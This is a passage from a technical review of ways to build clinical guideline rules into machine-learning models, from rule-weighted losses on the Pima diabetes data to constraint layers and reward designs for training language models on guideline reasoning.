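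The rules for the biopsy and census data also came from an extraction algorithm, presumably applied to a model trained on similar records, so they could add little that the records didn't already contain. Only the DNA rules came from outside the data, and two of the three methods lowered accuracy on that task.

A second set of tests in the thesis deliberately damages the training data by deleting records at random, adding random noise to the inputs, or flipping some of the recorded outcomes. The robustness score compares each network's performance before and after the damage, giving heavier damage more weight. Magnini applied all three kinds of damage to the Pima data, using a Logic Tensor Network with the two diabetes rules, in work that extends the 2025 study by Magnini and colleagues. The network was highly robust to all three, and it beat the conventional models on recall, balanced accuracy,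 F1 and the Matthews correlation.

This is the best evidence so far that rules in training protect against bad data, and the penalty formula partly explains why. If 30 percent of the outcomes are flipped, the recorded share of diabetes in a group with a true rate of 70 percent falls to 58 percent. A penalty with λ = 0.5 raises the prediction to 0.72, close to the true rate, because the rule's output doesn't depend on the damaged labels. Errors in the inputs can still change that output. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL would push a glucose reading of 130 below rule 1's limit 42 percent of the time.

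Robustness is also easy to achieve for the wrong reason. Damage to the records would not affect a program that ignored them, so a developer should report the score on undamaged test patients next to the robustness score, and include the rule program in the comparison.

### When the guideline changes after training

In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose threshold for diagnosing diabetes from 140 to 126 mg/dL. Suppose a hospital had trained a network the year before with the rule that a reading below 140 means no diabetes. After the change, the network's predictions would stay the same, but its adherence to the guideline would fall because readings from 126 to 139 now met the threshold for diabetes.

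The diagnoses in the records also change, but later than the guideline. A patient with a reading of 130 counted as healthy in 1996 and, after a confirming test, as diabetic in 1998, although the disease had not changed. If the hospital retrains the model, it can end up combining the old rule with new records or the new rule with old ones. The table shows the best prediction for patients in the affected band, using invented rates of 90 percent diabetic in the new records and 10 percent in the old.

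| Retraining with | Rule's answer | Share recorded as diabetic | Weight, α = 1.5 | Penalty, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, new records | healthy | 90% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| New rule, old records | diabetes | 10% | 0.22 | 0.64 |

In both rows, the weighted network ends up following the records, while the penalized network, at a λ above 1, follows the rule however many records there are. In the first row this is a serious fault in the penalized network, because it keeps predicting no diabetes for patients whom every doctor now treats as diabetic. In the second row the penalized network does better, because the rule is current and the records are out of date.

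New data can also take a long time to outweigh an old rule. Suppose the hospital has five years of old records, adds records at the same yearly rate and retrains on all of them with the old rule still in the code. A data-only network would start classing these patients as diabetic after about five years. With α = 1.5, the share of them recorded as diabetic has to pass 71 percent, which takes about 17 years. Discarding the old records for the affected band, or relabelling them from the stored readings, fixes this immediately.

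Hospitals may not notice that their rules are old. Sirocchi and colleagues had several conflicting diabetes guidelines to choose from, and they used one that earlier researchers had already written as rules, although it was neither the latest nor the most comprehensive. Sirocchi and Montagna chose KINS partly because it is supposed to tolerate imperfect knowledge. With the rule weights fixed, though, the rest of the network has to learn to cancel a wrong rule, which requires patient records.

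A change in treatment guidelines has a similar effect. In *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials*, Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues (2025) used records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis that predate the current guideline and span a period when new drugs became available. They point out that the standard of care may have shifted while the records accumulated. If it did, a single comparison with "usual care" mixes several standards. A developer with such records should at least split them by date before checking how often the records agree with the rule.

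### When doctors are right to depart

A record that contradicts the guideline may also describe a good decision, as with the woman with heart failure described earlier, whose doctor stopped the drug that made her feet swell. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), in *CancerGUIDE*, list patients' preferences, the availability of drugs, hospitals' own protocols and doctors' experience as factors outside the guideline that affect treatment decisions. They cite a 2016 review by Arts and colleagues of why doctors knowingly depart from guidelines.

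How a network handles departures from a rule depends on whether the dataset contains the reason for them. Suppose a developer writes a rule that recommends metformin for type 2 diabetes and forgets the exception for severe kidney disease. Doctors never prescribe it to those patients, and kidney function is one of the inputs, so the weighted network can learn the exception. Its best prediction for these patients is 0. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, the best prediction is 0.60, so the network recommends a drug that could harm them.

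Patient preferences and drug shortages usually aren't recorded in the data. Two patients with identical values may get different treatments because one of them declined the drug, and the network can only learn the rate at which such patients take it. If 60 percent of eligible patients take the drug, a weight of α = 1.5 raises the prediction to 0.79, and a penalty of the same strength raises it to 0.84. The higher prediction does little harm if the output is a recommendation, but a pharmacy that used it to plan its stock would order too much.

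Some departures from the guideline are unjustified. Unell and colleagues also cite studies in which patients who received guideline treatment had better outcomes, including longer survival, though part of that difference may arise because doctors depart from the guideline more often for frail patients. Neither loss distinguishes a justified departure from a mistake, so a clinician has to read a sample of the records that contradict the rule. The rule probably lacks an exception if these records cluster in patients with some recorded condition, whereas scattered contradictions probably mean that the reason is missing from the data.

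#### Rules that fit one population better than another

Some rules that are right on average are wrong for a particular group. In its advice on diabetes testing, the American Diabetes Association treats a BMI of 25 as overweight for most adults but uses 23 for Asian Americans. Rule 2 predicts good health for women with low glucose and a BMI of up to 25, so it would do so for an Asian American woman with low glucose and a BMI of 24, even though the association regards her as overweight.

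In this case the weight is no safer than the penalty. If 15 percent of such women became diabetic, the best prediction would be about 0.07 with α = 1.5 and 0.06 with λ = 1.5, less than half the true risk. The yes-or-no answer would be "healthy" either way, so accuracy would not reveal the error. The developer has to compute the rule's hit rate and the network's calibration separately for each group. This can't be done with the Pima data because all the women come from one population.

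### When the guideline decided the outcome

Often the recorded outcome comes from applying the guideline itself, unlike in the cases so far, where the guideline could get the outcome wrong. If a clinic records "diabetes" whenever a fasting reading reaches 126, and a developer trains a network on those readings with the rule "126 or above means diabetes", the rule and the record agree for every patient the rule covers.

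In an invented example, 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a glucose reading of 126 or more. In the first dataset, the outcome is the clinic's diagnosis, which is based on that reading. In the second, an eye doctor who doesn't know the glucose values examines every patient ten years later for damage to the retina, a common complication of diabetes. Sixty of the 200 have it. For this dataset, the rule becomes "126 or above means retinal damage".

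| Recorded outcome | Covered patients with the outcome | Data-only prediction | Weight, α = 1.5 | Penalty, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from the same reading | 200 of 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retinal damage ten years later | 60 of 200 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the rule term only multiplies the loss for patients whom the data term already pushes in the same direction. This may speed up training, but it adds no information. The network's accuracy, relative accuracy and adherence will all look excellent, but none of them measures whether the guideline helps patients. In the second row, the rule and the records disagree about 140 people, so the choice of loss matters and the results can show whether the rule is good.

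Partial circularity is harder to spot. Suppose diabetes is equally common, at 20 percent, among patients whom a guideline flags and patients whom it doesn't, and that the clinic tests everyone in the first group but only half of the second. The records will show 20 percent and 10 percent, and the rule will appear to double the risk. (These numbers are invented too.)

The Pima outcome mostly avoids this problem because Sirocchi and colleagues used diagnoses made after the glucose test. Rule 1 is wrong for 65 of the women it covers, which couldn't happen if the same reading had decided the outcome. But a diabetes diagnosis normally rests on glucose, so the network is largely predicting a later measurement of one of its own inputs. An outcome such as kidney failure or loss of sight would test the rules more strictly.

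Labels that follow the guideline are legitimate if the task is to find out what the guideline recommends. For *CancerGUIDE*, 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours tracing 121 lung cancer patients through a guideline's decision tree. Unell and colleagues chose these labels over the recorded treatments because doctors sometimes have reasons to depart from guidelines. A system that scores well on such labels navigates the guideline correctly, but its patients would not necessarily live longer.

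Hruza and colleagues describe a way to evaluate treatment rules from patient records. They estimate what the average outcome would have been if everyone had received the treatment that a decision rule recommends, and compare it with the average outcome under actual care and with the same estimate for the guideline. One method uses the patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment and gives more weight to those who were less likely to receive it. If one in four similar patients received it, each of those who did counts four times.

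The method assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A doctor's unrecorded judgement can easily violate this assumption. The method also needs many patients. In a simulation where a new rule was exactly as good as actual care, the weighting estimates were nearly unbiased with 2,000 patients. With 200, they were off by nine percentage points on average, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 30 percent of the time. A method that modelled the outcome directly did much better, but the researchers had given it the correct model.

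### Telling the failures apart

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from the rules changes sign between folds | Too few patients | Repeat with other random splits and convert the gain into a number of patients |
| Adherence drops although nobody retrained the network | New edition of the guideline | Run the old and new rule programs on the same patients and count the changed answers |
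| The network contradicts recent records within one range of values | Outdated rule with a strong penalty | Retrain with λ = 0 and compare predictions in that range |
| Errors on covered patients cluster in one group | Missing exception, or a rule that fits the group badly | Compute the rule's hit rate by group and have a clinician read the contradicting records |
| The rule is right for nearly every covered patient and the rule term changes nothing | Circular outcome | Find out who decided the outcome and from which measurements, then test on an independent one |
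| The rule is often wrong and the rule weight still changes nothing | The weight has faded during training | Check whether scores under the rule exceed the data-only network's by about log(1 + α) |

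## Enforcing the guideline outside the loss

Rules in the loss make a network more likely to agree with the guideline, but the trained network can still contradict a rule for any particular patient. Even at α = 3, the diabetes network misclassified about 3 percent of the women whom the guideline got right. Noisy records only partly explain such errors, which can also occur when the training labels are perfect. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to screen radiotherapy requests against four exact rules. One rule sends a request to a physicist if the dose it demands for the tumour region exceeds the maximum it allows there. A program labelled all 200,000 training requests without error, yet three of these networks made 3, 1 and 0 mistakes on about 417,000 test requests. Three earlier networks, trained only on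 typical kinds of request, made between 2,742 and 5,803 mistakes.

The rule program can at least find such mistakes. Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws, such as an outdated dose threshold, in 18 networks. Comparing the networks' decisions with the program's revealed all of them. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given only the protocol and the networks' weights, identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18, but correctly judged only two of five unflawed networks to be free of flaws. Anyone who has the rules as code can also use them to correct the networks' answers directly.

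### Checking the network's answers

The simplest correction is to discard predictions that contradict a rule. When Sirocchi and colleagues removed about 42 predictions this way, accuracy rose from 0.767 to 0.779, but the second figure excludes the women whose predictions were discarded. Across all 768 women, the number of correct predictions fell from about 589 to about 565, or from 77 to 74 percent.

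Sensitivity rose from 0.603 to 0.647 for the same reason. The data-only network never contradicted rule 2, so the check discarded only "healthy" predictions for women covered by rule 1. About 19 of these women developed diabetes, so discarding their predictions removed about 19 missed cases from the calculation without identifying any new ones. Precision stayed at 0.692 because the check discarded no predictions of diabetes.

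The value of the filter therefore depends on what happens to the 42 women. If a doctor reviews their cases, the hospital needs one review for every 18 patients, and the network and the guideline were correct about equally often in this group. If nobody reviews them, the women get no answer.

### Letting the rules vote

An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, produces a prediction for every woman. In Sirocchi and colleagues' version, the rule program votes 1 for a woman under rule 1, 0 for a woman under rule 2 and 0.5 for everyone else. The ensemble adds this vote to the data-only network's probability and predicts diabetes if the sum is at least 1. The woman with a BMI of 34 and a glucose of 150 gets 1 + 0.30 = 1.30, so the ensemble predicts diabetes, as it would for any woman under rule 1. A woman no rule covers still needs a network probability of at least 0.5 to be classed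 as diabetic, and a woman under rule 2 needs a probability of 1.

The ensemble correctly classified every woman whom the rules had classified correctly. Sensitivity rose from 0.598 to 0.668 and precision fell from 0.690 to 0.653, while the drop in accuracy from 0.765 to 0.759 was not significant. The ensemble found about 19 more cases and raised 23 more false alarms, which is the tradeoff calculated earlier for full adherence.

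Sirocchi and colleagues suggest tuning the ensemble by moving its threshold. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 would let the network overrule rule 1, because a woman under that rule would count as diabetic only if the network gave her at least 0.2. Lowering it to 0.8 would let the network overrule rule 2 but not rule 1. The cut-off for the 503 uncovered women would also move, to 0.7 at the higher threshold and 0.3 at the lower one. These results differ from the researchers' own account, in which the network would decide only for women without a rule above 1 and could overrule the rules below 1.

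Changing the vote avoids this. If the threshold stays at 1 and rule 1 gets a vote of 0.71, the cut-off drops to 0.29 for women covered by the rule and stays at 0.5 for everyone else. These cut-offs give the same decisions as an ideal network trained at α = 1.5, and they leave the data-only network's predicted risks unchanged.

In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested a one-sided version, in which rules can raise an alert but not cancel one, in three South Korean hospitals. Their system reviews prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. It has 44 rules about the patient, such as dose limits for poor kidney function, and 1,129 about drug interactions. If any rule applies, the prescription gets a risk of 1. Otherwise it gets the risk estimated by a machine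 learning model trained on 75,200 past prescriptions. Pharmacists then review the alerts.

Of the 1,880 prescriptions in validation, 120 needed a pharmacist's intervention. The system flagged all 120 and raised 522 alerts in total. Its design helps explain this result, since a prescription is missed only if neither part flags it. Each test lasted between one and five days.

The value of 1 is not an estimate of risk, though. At the first hospital, at most 12 of the 67 prescriptions that the rules flagged during validation needed intervention. In pilot tests, about one alert in eight was technically wrong, sometimes because the program had retrieved outdated laboratory results. The team revised nine rules and added six.

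### A final layer that satisfies the rules

If a program corrects a network's outputs only after training, the network does not learn to account for the corrections. Some researchers therefore build the correction into the network as a final layer. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) uses a layer that finds the nearest outputs to the network's raw outputs that satisfy every rule that applies to the case, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes. The layer solves a small optimisation problem for each case, formulated so that gradients can pass through it during training.

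If rule 1 requires the diabetes network's single output, a probability p, to be at least 0.5, the nearest permitted output is max(p, 0.5), so 0.30 becomes 0.50 and 0.70 stays the same. When the layer raises a woman's probability to 0.50, a small change in p doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and her record contributes nothing to training. For the diabetes rules, such a layer would do little that a simple override couldn't.

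Enforcing rules outside the loss does more when a network has many outputs. Pal and Li classified blood cells by type, using a layer designed to enforce rules that require at least one matching cell type to get a high probability if certain marker genes are active enough. The stricter version of the layer satisfied the rules for essentially all cells whose rules did not contradict one another. Networks trained with a penalty for breaking the same rules satisfied them less often, even when training started from a network already trained on data alone.

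The layer also improved classification when labelled cells were scarce. With more labelled cells, the unconstrained network became the most accurate, although it broke the rules far more often. The program skips the layer for cells with contradictory rules, so the guarantee does not cover them.

On a separate task, the stricter layer took about 29 milliseconds per prediction, compared with less than a microsecond for a plain network. This delay is negligible for a clinic that assesses one patient at a time. However, the optimisation problem can grow exponentially with the number of rules that apply at once, so a long guideline with many overlapping rules could make the layer too slow.

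*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes a different layer, CCN+, for rules that connect yes-or-no outputs. The developer puts the outputs in a fixed order, and the layer adjusts each one in turn to satisfy the rules that link it to earlier ones. With the rule "diabetic eye disease implies diabetes", the eye disease prediction comes first, and the layer corrects the diabetes prediction if the two conflict. The order determines which of two conflicting predictions the layer changes, so the choice of order matters medically.

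### Building the rules into the model

Sirocchi and colleagues also put the two diabetes rules at the top of a decision tree. Their program sorts the women into those under rule 1, those under rule 2 and those under neither. It labels everyone under rule 2 healthy, because all the women in that group were, and grows a separate tree for each of the other two groups. Accuracy fell from 0.713 to 0.695. When Sirocchi and Montagna tried the same idea, it fell from 0.721 to 0.676. The drop is probably due in part to each tree having fewer records to learn from (about 195 training women under rule 1).

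Such a tree doesn't enforce rule 1 either. The rule determines which branch a woman follows, but that branch can still end in "healthy".

Sirocchi and Montagna got better results when they grew the tree on all the women first and then gave the two clinical rules priority over the tree's own rules. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.721 to 0.726, and sensitivity rose from 0.711 to 0.768, with about 15 more cases detected and 10 more false alarms.

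#### Rule modules and a loop

A rule can be built into a neural network as a module. KINS adds a small sub-network for each rule, which reads the same inputs as the main network and outputs a number for how well they satisfy the rule's formula. When Sirocchi and Montagna added such modules, with fixed weights, to a network, sensitivity rose from 0.746 to 0.783 and accuracy from 0.752 to 0.759. The network detected about 10 more cases and raised 5 more false alarms.

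This apparently favorable trade-off did not recur in the paper's second experiment. Adding the same two rules there identified about 6 more cases but produced 28 more false alarms, and accuracy fell from 0.771 to 0.741. Sirocchi and Montagna report no significance tests for either result.

The second experiment was part of a loop. A network was trained with the two rules built in, and a small decision tree was used to extract new rules from it. These were added to the original two, and fresh networks were trained with the longer list. One extracted rule predicts diabetes for women with a glucose of at most 121.5 and a BMI above 40.75. It is wrong for 21 of the 33 women it covers, but adding it gave the highest sensitivity of all, 0.825, compared with 0.765 for the network with no rules.

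The difference amounts to about 16 cases, but only 12 of the women covered by the new rule developed diabetes, so at least four of the extra cases must be women it does not cover. The gain came with about 28 more false alarms. The network with all four extracted rules scored almost exactly the same as the network with none. The counts for the extracted rules add up to all 768 women, so the new networks may have been scored partly on women whose records had produced the rules.

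#### Learnable thresholds

Logical Neural Networks turn the whole model into a formula whose parts training can adjust. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied them to the Pima data. In "glucose is high and BMI is high", each condition has a degree of truth, x or y, between 0 and 1. The "and" becomes

max(0, min(1, β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)))

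When β and both weights are 1, degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Training adjusts β, the weights and the threshold inside each condition, under constraints that keep the operator close to ordinary logic.

The formula with just these two conditions, which has the same form as rule 1, found 20 of the 55 diabetic women in the test set. The best formula predicts diabetes from either family history and age or a combination of six measurements. Its accuracy was 80.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for a random forest, a difference of five or six women in a test set of 154. None of the conventional models' accuracies corresponds to a whole number of women out of 154, so these models were probably not tested on the same women as the formulas.

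The learned thresholds look little like a guideline. In the best formula, the glucose threshold is 37.8 mg/dL and the BMI threshold is 13.5, and nearly all women exceed both. A two-hour glucose of 38 mg/dL is dangerously low, yet Lu and colleagues interpret thresholds below the median as a sign that even modest elevations matter.

A better explanation is that the model computes a condition's degree of truth as f · sigmoid(f − t), where f is the reading and t the threshold, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the highest glucose in the data, 199, counts as 1, a reading of 150 gives a degree of truth of 0.48 with a threshold of 38 and 0.40 with a threshold of 126. The threshold hardly affects the result, so a doctor shouldn't read it as a clinical cut-off.

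In *Predicting need for heart failure advanced therapies*, Zhang, Aaronson and colleagues (2023) initialised a network with four rules from cardiologists and the medical literature. Under one rule, a patient should be referred for a transplant or a mechanical pump if the heart pumps out a low share of its blood and systolic blood pressure is low. Training determined what counted as "low", which for blood pressure was about 82 to 84 mmHg. The team found the learned ranges consistent with those cardiologists use. The initial rules were only a starting point, since four of the seven rules in the finished model came from the data. A random forest ranked patients better than the network in cross-validation (an AUC of 0.818 against 0.747) but slightly worse on the final test set (0.842 against 0.855).

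### Guideline first, records second

Two studies went further and trained a network to copy an entire treatment guideline before it saw any patients. In the first, *Optimising the therapeutic response of statins using real‐world evidence and machine learning*, Krentz, Fournier and colleagues (2024) started with NICE's guidance on lowering cholesterol. The network learned to choose the recommended treatment with 99.7 percent accuracy. The team then continued training it on British primary care records from a sample of 9,675 adults on statins. The target was now a 25 percent reduction in non-HDL cholesterol, a measure of the harmful kinds. The guidance aims for 40 percent, but 25 percent was the median reduction in the records.

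The refined network sometimes disagreed with the guideline, and the team accepted a disagreement only if other patients' outcomes supported it. They first computed Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, and treated patients with similar values as "digital twins". The program then compared twins who received the guideline's treatment with twins who received the network's choice, and accepted the disagreement if a test of the two success rates gave a p-value below 0.05.

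For up to 20 percent of patients, statin doses smaller than the guidance recommends were associated with larger falls in cholesterol. Krentz and colleagues can't explain this from their data, but suggest that patients on smaller doses have fewer side effects and take their tablets more reliably. Doctors may also have chosen smaller doses for patients who differed in ways the records don't show. Twins are alike only in the factors that influenced the network, so the comparison doesn't control for anything the network ignored. Two members of the team own shares in Metadvice, a company involved in both studies.

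The second study covers a much harder decision, the choice among 38 drug combinations for type 2 diabetes. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026) combined European and American guidelines with expert knowledge in a decision tree with 61 inputs. They trained a network on artificial patients until it reproduced the tree's choices slightly more than 85 percent of the time. During this training, they fed random noise into extra inputs reserved for information the guidelines don't use. They later used these inputs for four numbers, calculated from continuous glucose monitor data, that describe how a patient produces and responds to insulin.

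Refinement used 597 treatment periods from a specialist clinic, with another 256 for testing. A treatment counted as successful if it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, by at least 0.3 percentage points without weight gain in heavier patients. Refinement raised the network's accuracy at predicting success from 53 to 62 percent but lowered its agreement with the guidelines from 85 to 67 percent. The second stage had no penalty or other constraint to keep the network close to the guidelines. Some of the departures may also be errors left over from the first stage, after which the network still disagreed with the guidelines in about one case in seven.

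In the test records, 51 percent of all treatments succeeded, compared with 54 percent of the 37 that strictly followed the guidelines and 65 percent of the 34 that matched the network's advice. The gap between the last two groups is three or four patients, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.48. The team split the data by treatment period, so the same patient could appear in both training and testing.

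Lozhkina and colleagues tested departures against digital twins more strictly than the statin study did. They required at least 10 twins, corrected for multiple comparisons and excluded groups with clinically important differences in HbA1c or BMI. Of 69 departures with enough data, 39 passed. The largest group of departures dropped insulin and kept a GLP-1 drug, which lowers both glucose and weight.

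Twelve general practitioners and twelve endocrinologists then compared the network's advice for 18 patients with the guidelines' advice. They often considered the network's advice reasonable but did not routinely follow it. They objected to the cost and possible side effects when the network recommended replacing a GLP-1 drug with another class, and they wanted to reduce the insulin dose gradually when it recommended replacing insulin. For a group with an average HbA1c of 8.3 percent, they thought glucose was too high to consider stopping insulin.

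The network's target does not include cost or tapering, and the study did not consider doses, so more training on the same records would not answer these objections. The acceptance rate did not differ significantly between the two kinds of doctor. Their opinions show how clinicians react to such advice, but the study includes no outcomes for patients treated according to it.

### Choosing a method

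The table compares the methods on the Pima data. Each row gives the change from the same kind of model without the rules, reconstructed from published averages. The starting models differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Does it always follow rule 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding contradictions | 0 | 0 | Yes, but 42 women get no answer |
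| Ensemble with a vote of 1 | 19 | 23 | Yes |
| Clinical rules ahead of a tree's own rules | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Rules as a tree's first splits | 3 | 37 | No |
| KINS modules, two experiments | 10 and 6 | 5 and 28 | No |
| Rule-weighted loss, α = 3 | 33 | 41 | No |

A hospital should first decide which rules the system must never break. Rule 1 is a poor candidate because it is wrong for 30 percent of the women it covers. A rule against giving patients with kidney failure a drug that would be dangerous for them is a good candidate, and it belongs in a program that overrides the network. There is then little reason to put the same rule in the loss as well. The program already fixes the answers for covered patients, so the rule weight can only change decisions for patients the rule doesn't cover. Those changes are unintended, and in the diabetes network they accounted for many of the extra cases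 and false alarms.

Rules that change often, such as those in the American Diabetes Association's yearly standards, are also easier to maintain outside the network. A developer can edit a line in a separate program and repeat the audit, whereas changing a rule in the loss, in a KINS module or in a copied guideline requires retraining and retesting the network.

If doctors will see the predicted risks, the rule should change the decision, not the predicted risk. The hospital can show a woman covered by rule 1 her estimated risk of 0.30 and still send her for a repeat test. Replacing the 0.30 with 1, as the prescription system does, is acceptable for sorting a pharmacist's queue but misleading as an estimate of a patient's risk.

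If the rules cover nearly every patient and must always override the network, the network can add little except a ranking. If they cover only a few patients, training has too few examples to learn from, but a program that applies the rules directly doesn't need any. *EndoGov* (2026), a system for endometrial cancer that runs its hard rules beside a language model, avoids constraints in training partly because the decisive subgroups are rare.

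The loss is still the better place for a rule that the hospital wants the network to learn from but also to override when the records strongly contradict it. It is also the only option here when the rule's inputs will be missing in use. For example, a network that estimates diabetes risk from photographs of the retina could train with rule 1 in its loss on patients whose glucose and BMI were on file, and then assess people for whom neither is known, which a rule program could not do.

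## Training language models on guideline logic

The diabetes rules are easy to run because BMI and glucose each have their own column in the data. Much of the information that guidelines use, such as symptoms, earlier treatments and scan findings, exists only in written notes, which a large language model can read. Developers also train these models on guidelines, but they use the rules to generate training text or to help score the model's answers, rather than to multiply a patient's error.

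A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning continues its training on example texts. The loss on each token is again cross-entropy, −log of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 for being right and the others score 0, the right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

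Training doesn't need to differentiate the score, so a rule program that returns only yes or no can supply it. For small networks, developers had to replace such a program with a smooth penalty. But if the program scores only the final answer and all four answers are right, they all get zero after the subtraction, and the model learns nothing about which had the better reasoning.

### MedGuideX: questions generated from rules

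*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from 841 guideline documents, most from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A language model extracted the recommendations and wrote each as a decision tree whose branches test conditions such as "age at least 65". A converter then turned the trees into 2,793 short Python functions that each take a patient's values and return the recommended action.

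To make a training question, a program draws a set of patient values, runs the function, and records the action and the branches that led to it. A language model then writes out those branches as a chain of reasoning. The program ensures the questions cover every branch and limits the cases in which the function recommends nothing.

About half the questions are counterfactual, meaning they hide one value and change another. With the diabetes rules, for example, such a question might give a woman's glucose as 150, hide her BMI, and state that the rules predict diabetes. It then asks what the rules would return if her glucose were 100. The model has to infer that her BMI is at least 30, because otherwise rule 1 would not have applied. With a glucose of 100, neither rule covers her, so the right reply is that the rules give no answer.

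Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on both kinds of question with the written-out reasoning. They then used GRPO on the ordinary questions only. An answer scored 1 if its final action matched the function's, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if its format was wrong. The fine-tuning examples therefore reflected the path through the tree, but the reward did not depend on it.

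| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 1,273 | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MedCaseReasoning (published case reports) | 897 | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (hospital patients with abdominal disease) | 1,000 | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason (emergency department visits) | 1,000 | 25.7% | 28.7% |

The average rose from 53.3 to 58.9 percent. The smaller model rose from 51.3 to 55.2 percent, which put it ahead of the untrained larger one.

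Roughly three quarters of this gain was available without running the rules as code. In a control experiment, a language model wrote answers and reasoning for the same questions directly from the guideline text. Training on these answers raised accuracy by 6.5 points on the case reports and 5.6 on the exam questions, compared with 8.7 and 6.9 for the executed rules. The form of the training material mattered more, since fine-tuning the 9B model on the raw guideline text lowered its average to 48.5 percent.

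The closest test of rule-following used guidelines that Shen and colleagues had kept out of training. Each model received the relevant passage and a complete description of the patient, and had to name the recommended action. MedGuideX-9B was right in 68.3 percent of 300 cases, against 58.7 percent for the untrained model and 64.3 percent for the control. Two model judges found a correct chain of reasoning in only about 60 percent of its answers, so some right actions came with a wrong or missing reason. (Another language model wrote the cases and the reference actions, so some of those may be wrong too.)

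Errors in the code also become errors in the training data. One function, on collecting urine samples from children, could recommend both a clean-catch sample and a catheter when the guideline called for only the catheter. Shen and colleagues reran every function and reproduced every stored answer, but this could not reveal the mistake because the faulty code gives the same wrong answer each time. They found it by comparing the function with the source.

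### GUIDER: a reward for the path

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, reward the reasoning itself. Their method, GUIDER, has the model write a "decision flow", a short numbered list of the findings that lead to a decision, before its answer. They trained the model mainly on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions derived from the decision trees in cancer guidelines.

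Scoring a path is harder than scoring an answer. Several paths can lead to the same correct decision, so a reward for matching one annotated path penalises the others. Bhatt and Zitnik call this path multiplicity. A correct path can also fail to determine the answer, which they call the path–answer gap. In one of their examples, a woman's lung cancer has returned after two lines of treatment and she is very weak. The correct path contains only the relapse and her poor general condition, which are not enough to choose between the three of the seven options that offer some form of palliative care.

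To allow for several paths, the model also writes four candidate flows for each training case. It learns to write them by fine-tuning on the annotated paths. Each candidate m gets a coverage score s for how much of the annotated path it contains, and the program turns these scores into weights w that add up to 1. The reward for the path is then

R(path) = sum over candidates of w · s · J

where J is the number of words that the model's flow and the candidate share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The total reward is

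R = A + λ · A · R(path)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.2.

Suppose there are only two candidates, one covering the whole annotated path (s = 1) and one covering half (s = 0.5). With GUIDER's settings, their weights are about 0.92 and 0.08. If the model's flow has an overlap of 0.5 with the first and 0.6 with the second, the path reward is 0.92 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48. The total is 1.10 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

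Multiplying by A, like the condition r = y in the rule-weighted loss, lets the guideline add to the signal only where it goes with a correct answer. A good path can therefore never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, whatever the value of λ. A rule penalty, however, overrides the records when λ is 1 or more. When all the answers in a group are right, λ has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which λ also scales. The path alone then determines which answers training favours, but a reward for the final answer would favour none of them.

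#### Adherence against accuracy

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B in several ways. Accuracy here means MedGUIDE's weighted accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored adherence by comparing each flow with the annotated path.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then GRPO rewarding answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning on paths and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
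| The same, then GRPO rewarding paths and answers | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Fine-tuning on the paths raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14 points. The diabetes networks show a similar trade-off, but there following the guideline lowers accuracy because rule 1 is wrong about 65 women. That cannot happen on MedGUIDE, where the correct answer is the one the guideline's tree leads to. Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the drop in accuracy to the path–answer gap and the restriction to a single path. Another likely cause is that the answer, a single letter at the end of a longer text, makes up only a small part of the fine-tuning loss.

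GUIDER mostly avoids the trade-off, at least on this benchmark. It also beat other reward designs that started from the same model. *Clinical-R1* (2025) sums separate rewards for a correct answer, a required layout and consistency, and reached 75.3 for accuracy and 70.4 for adherence. *FaithMed* (2026) adds a score for each reasoning step, weighted by λ, to the answer's score, and reached 77.8 and 66.9. Both designs can reward the reasoning behind a wrong answer.

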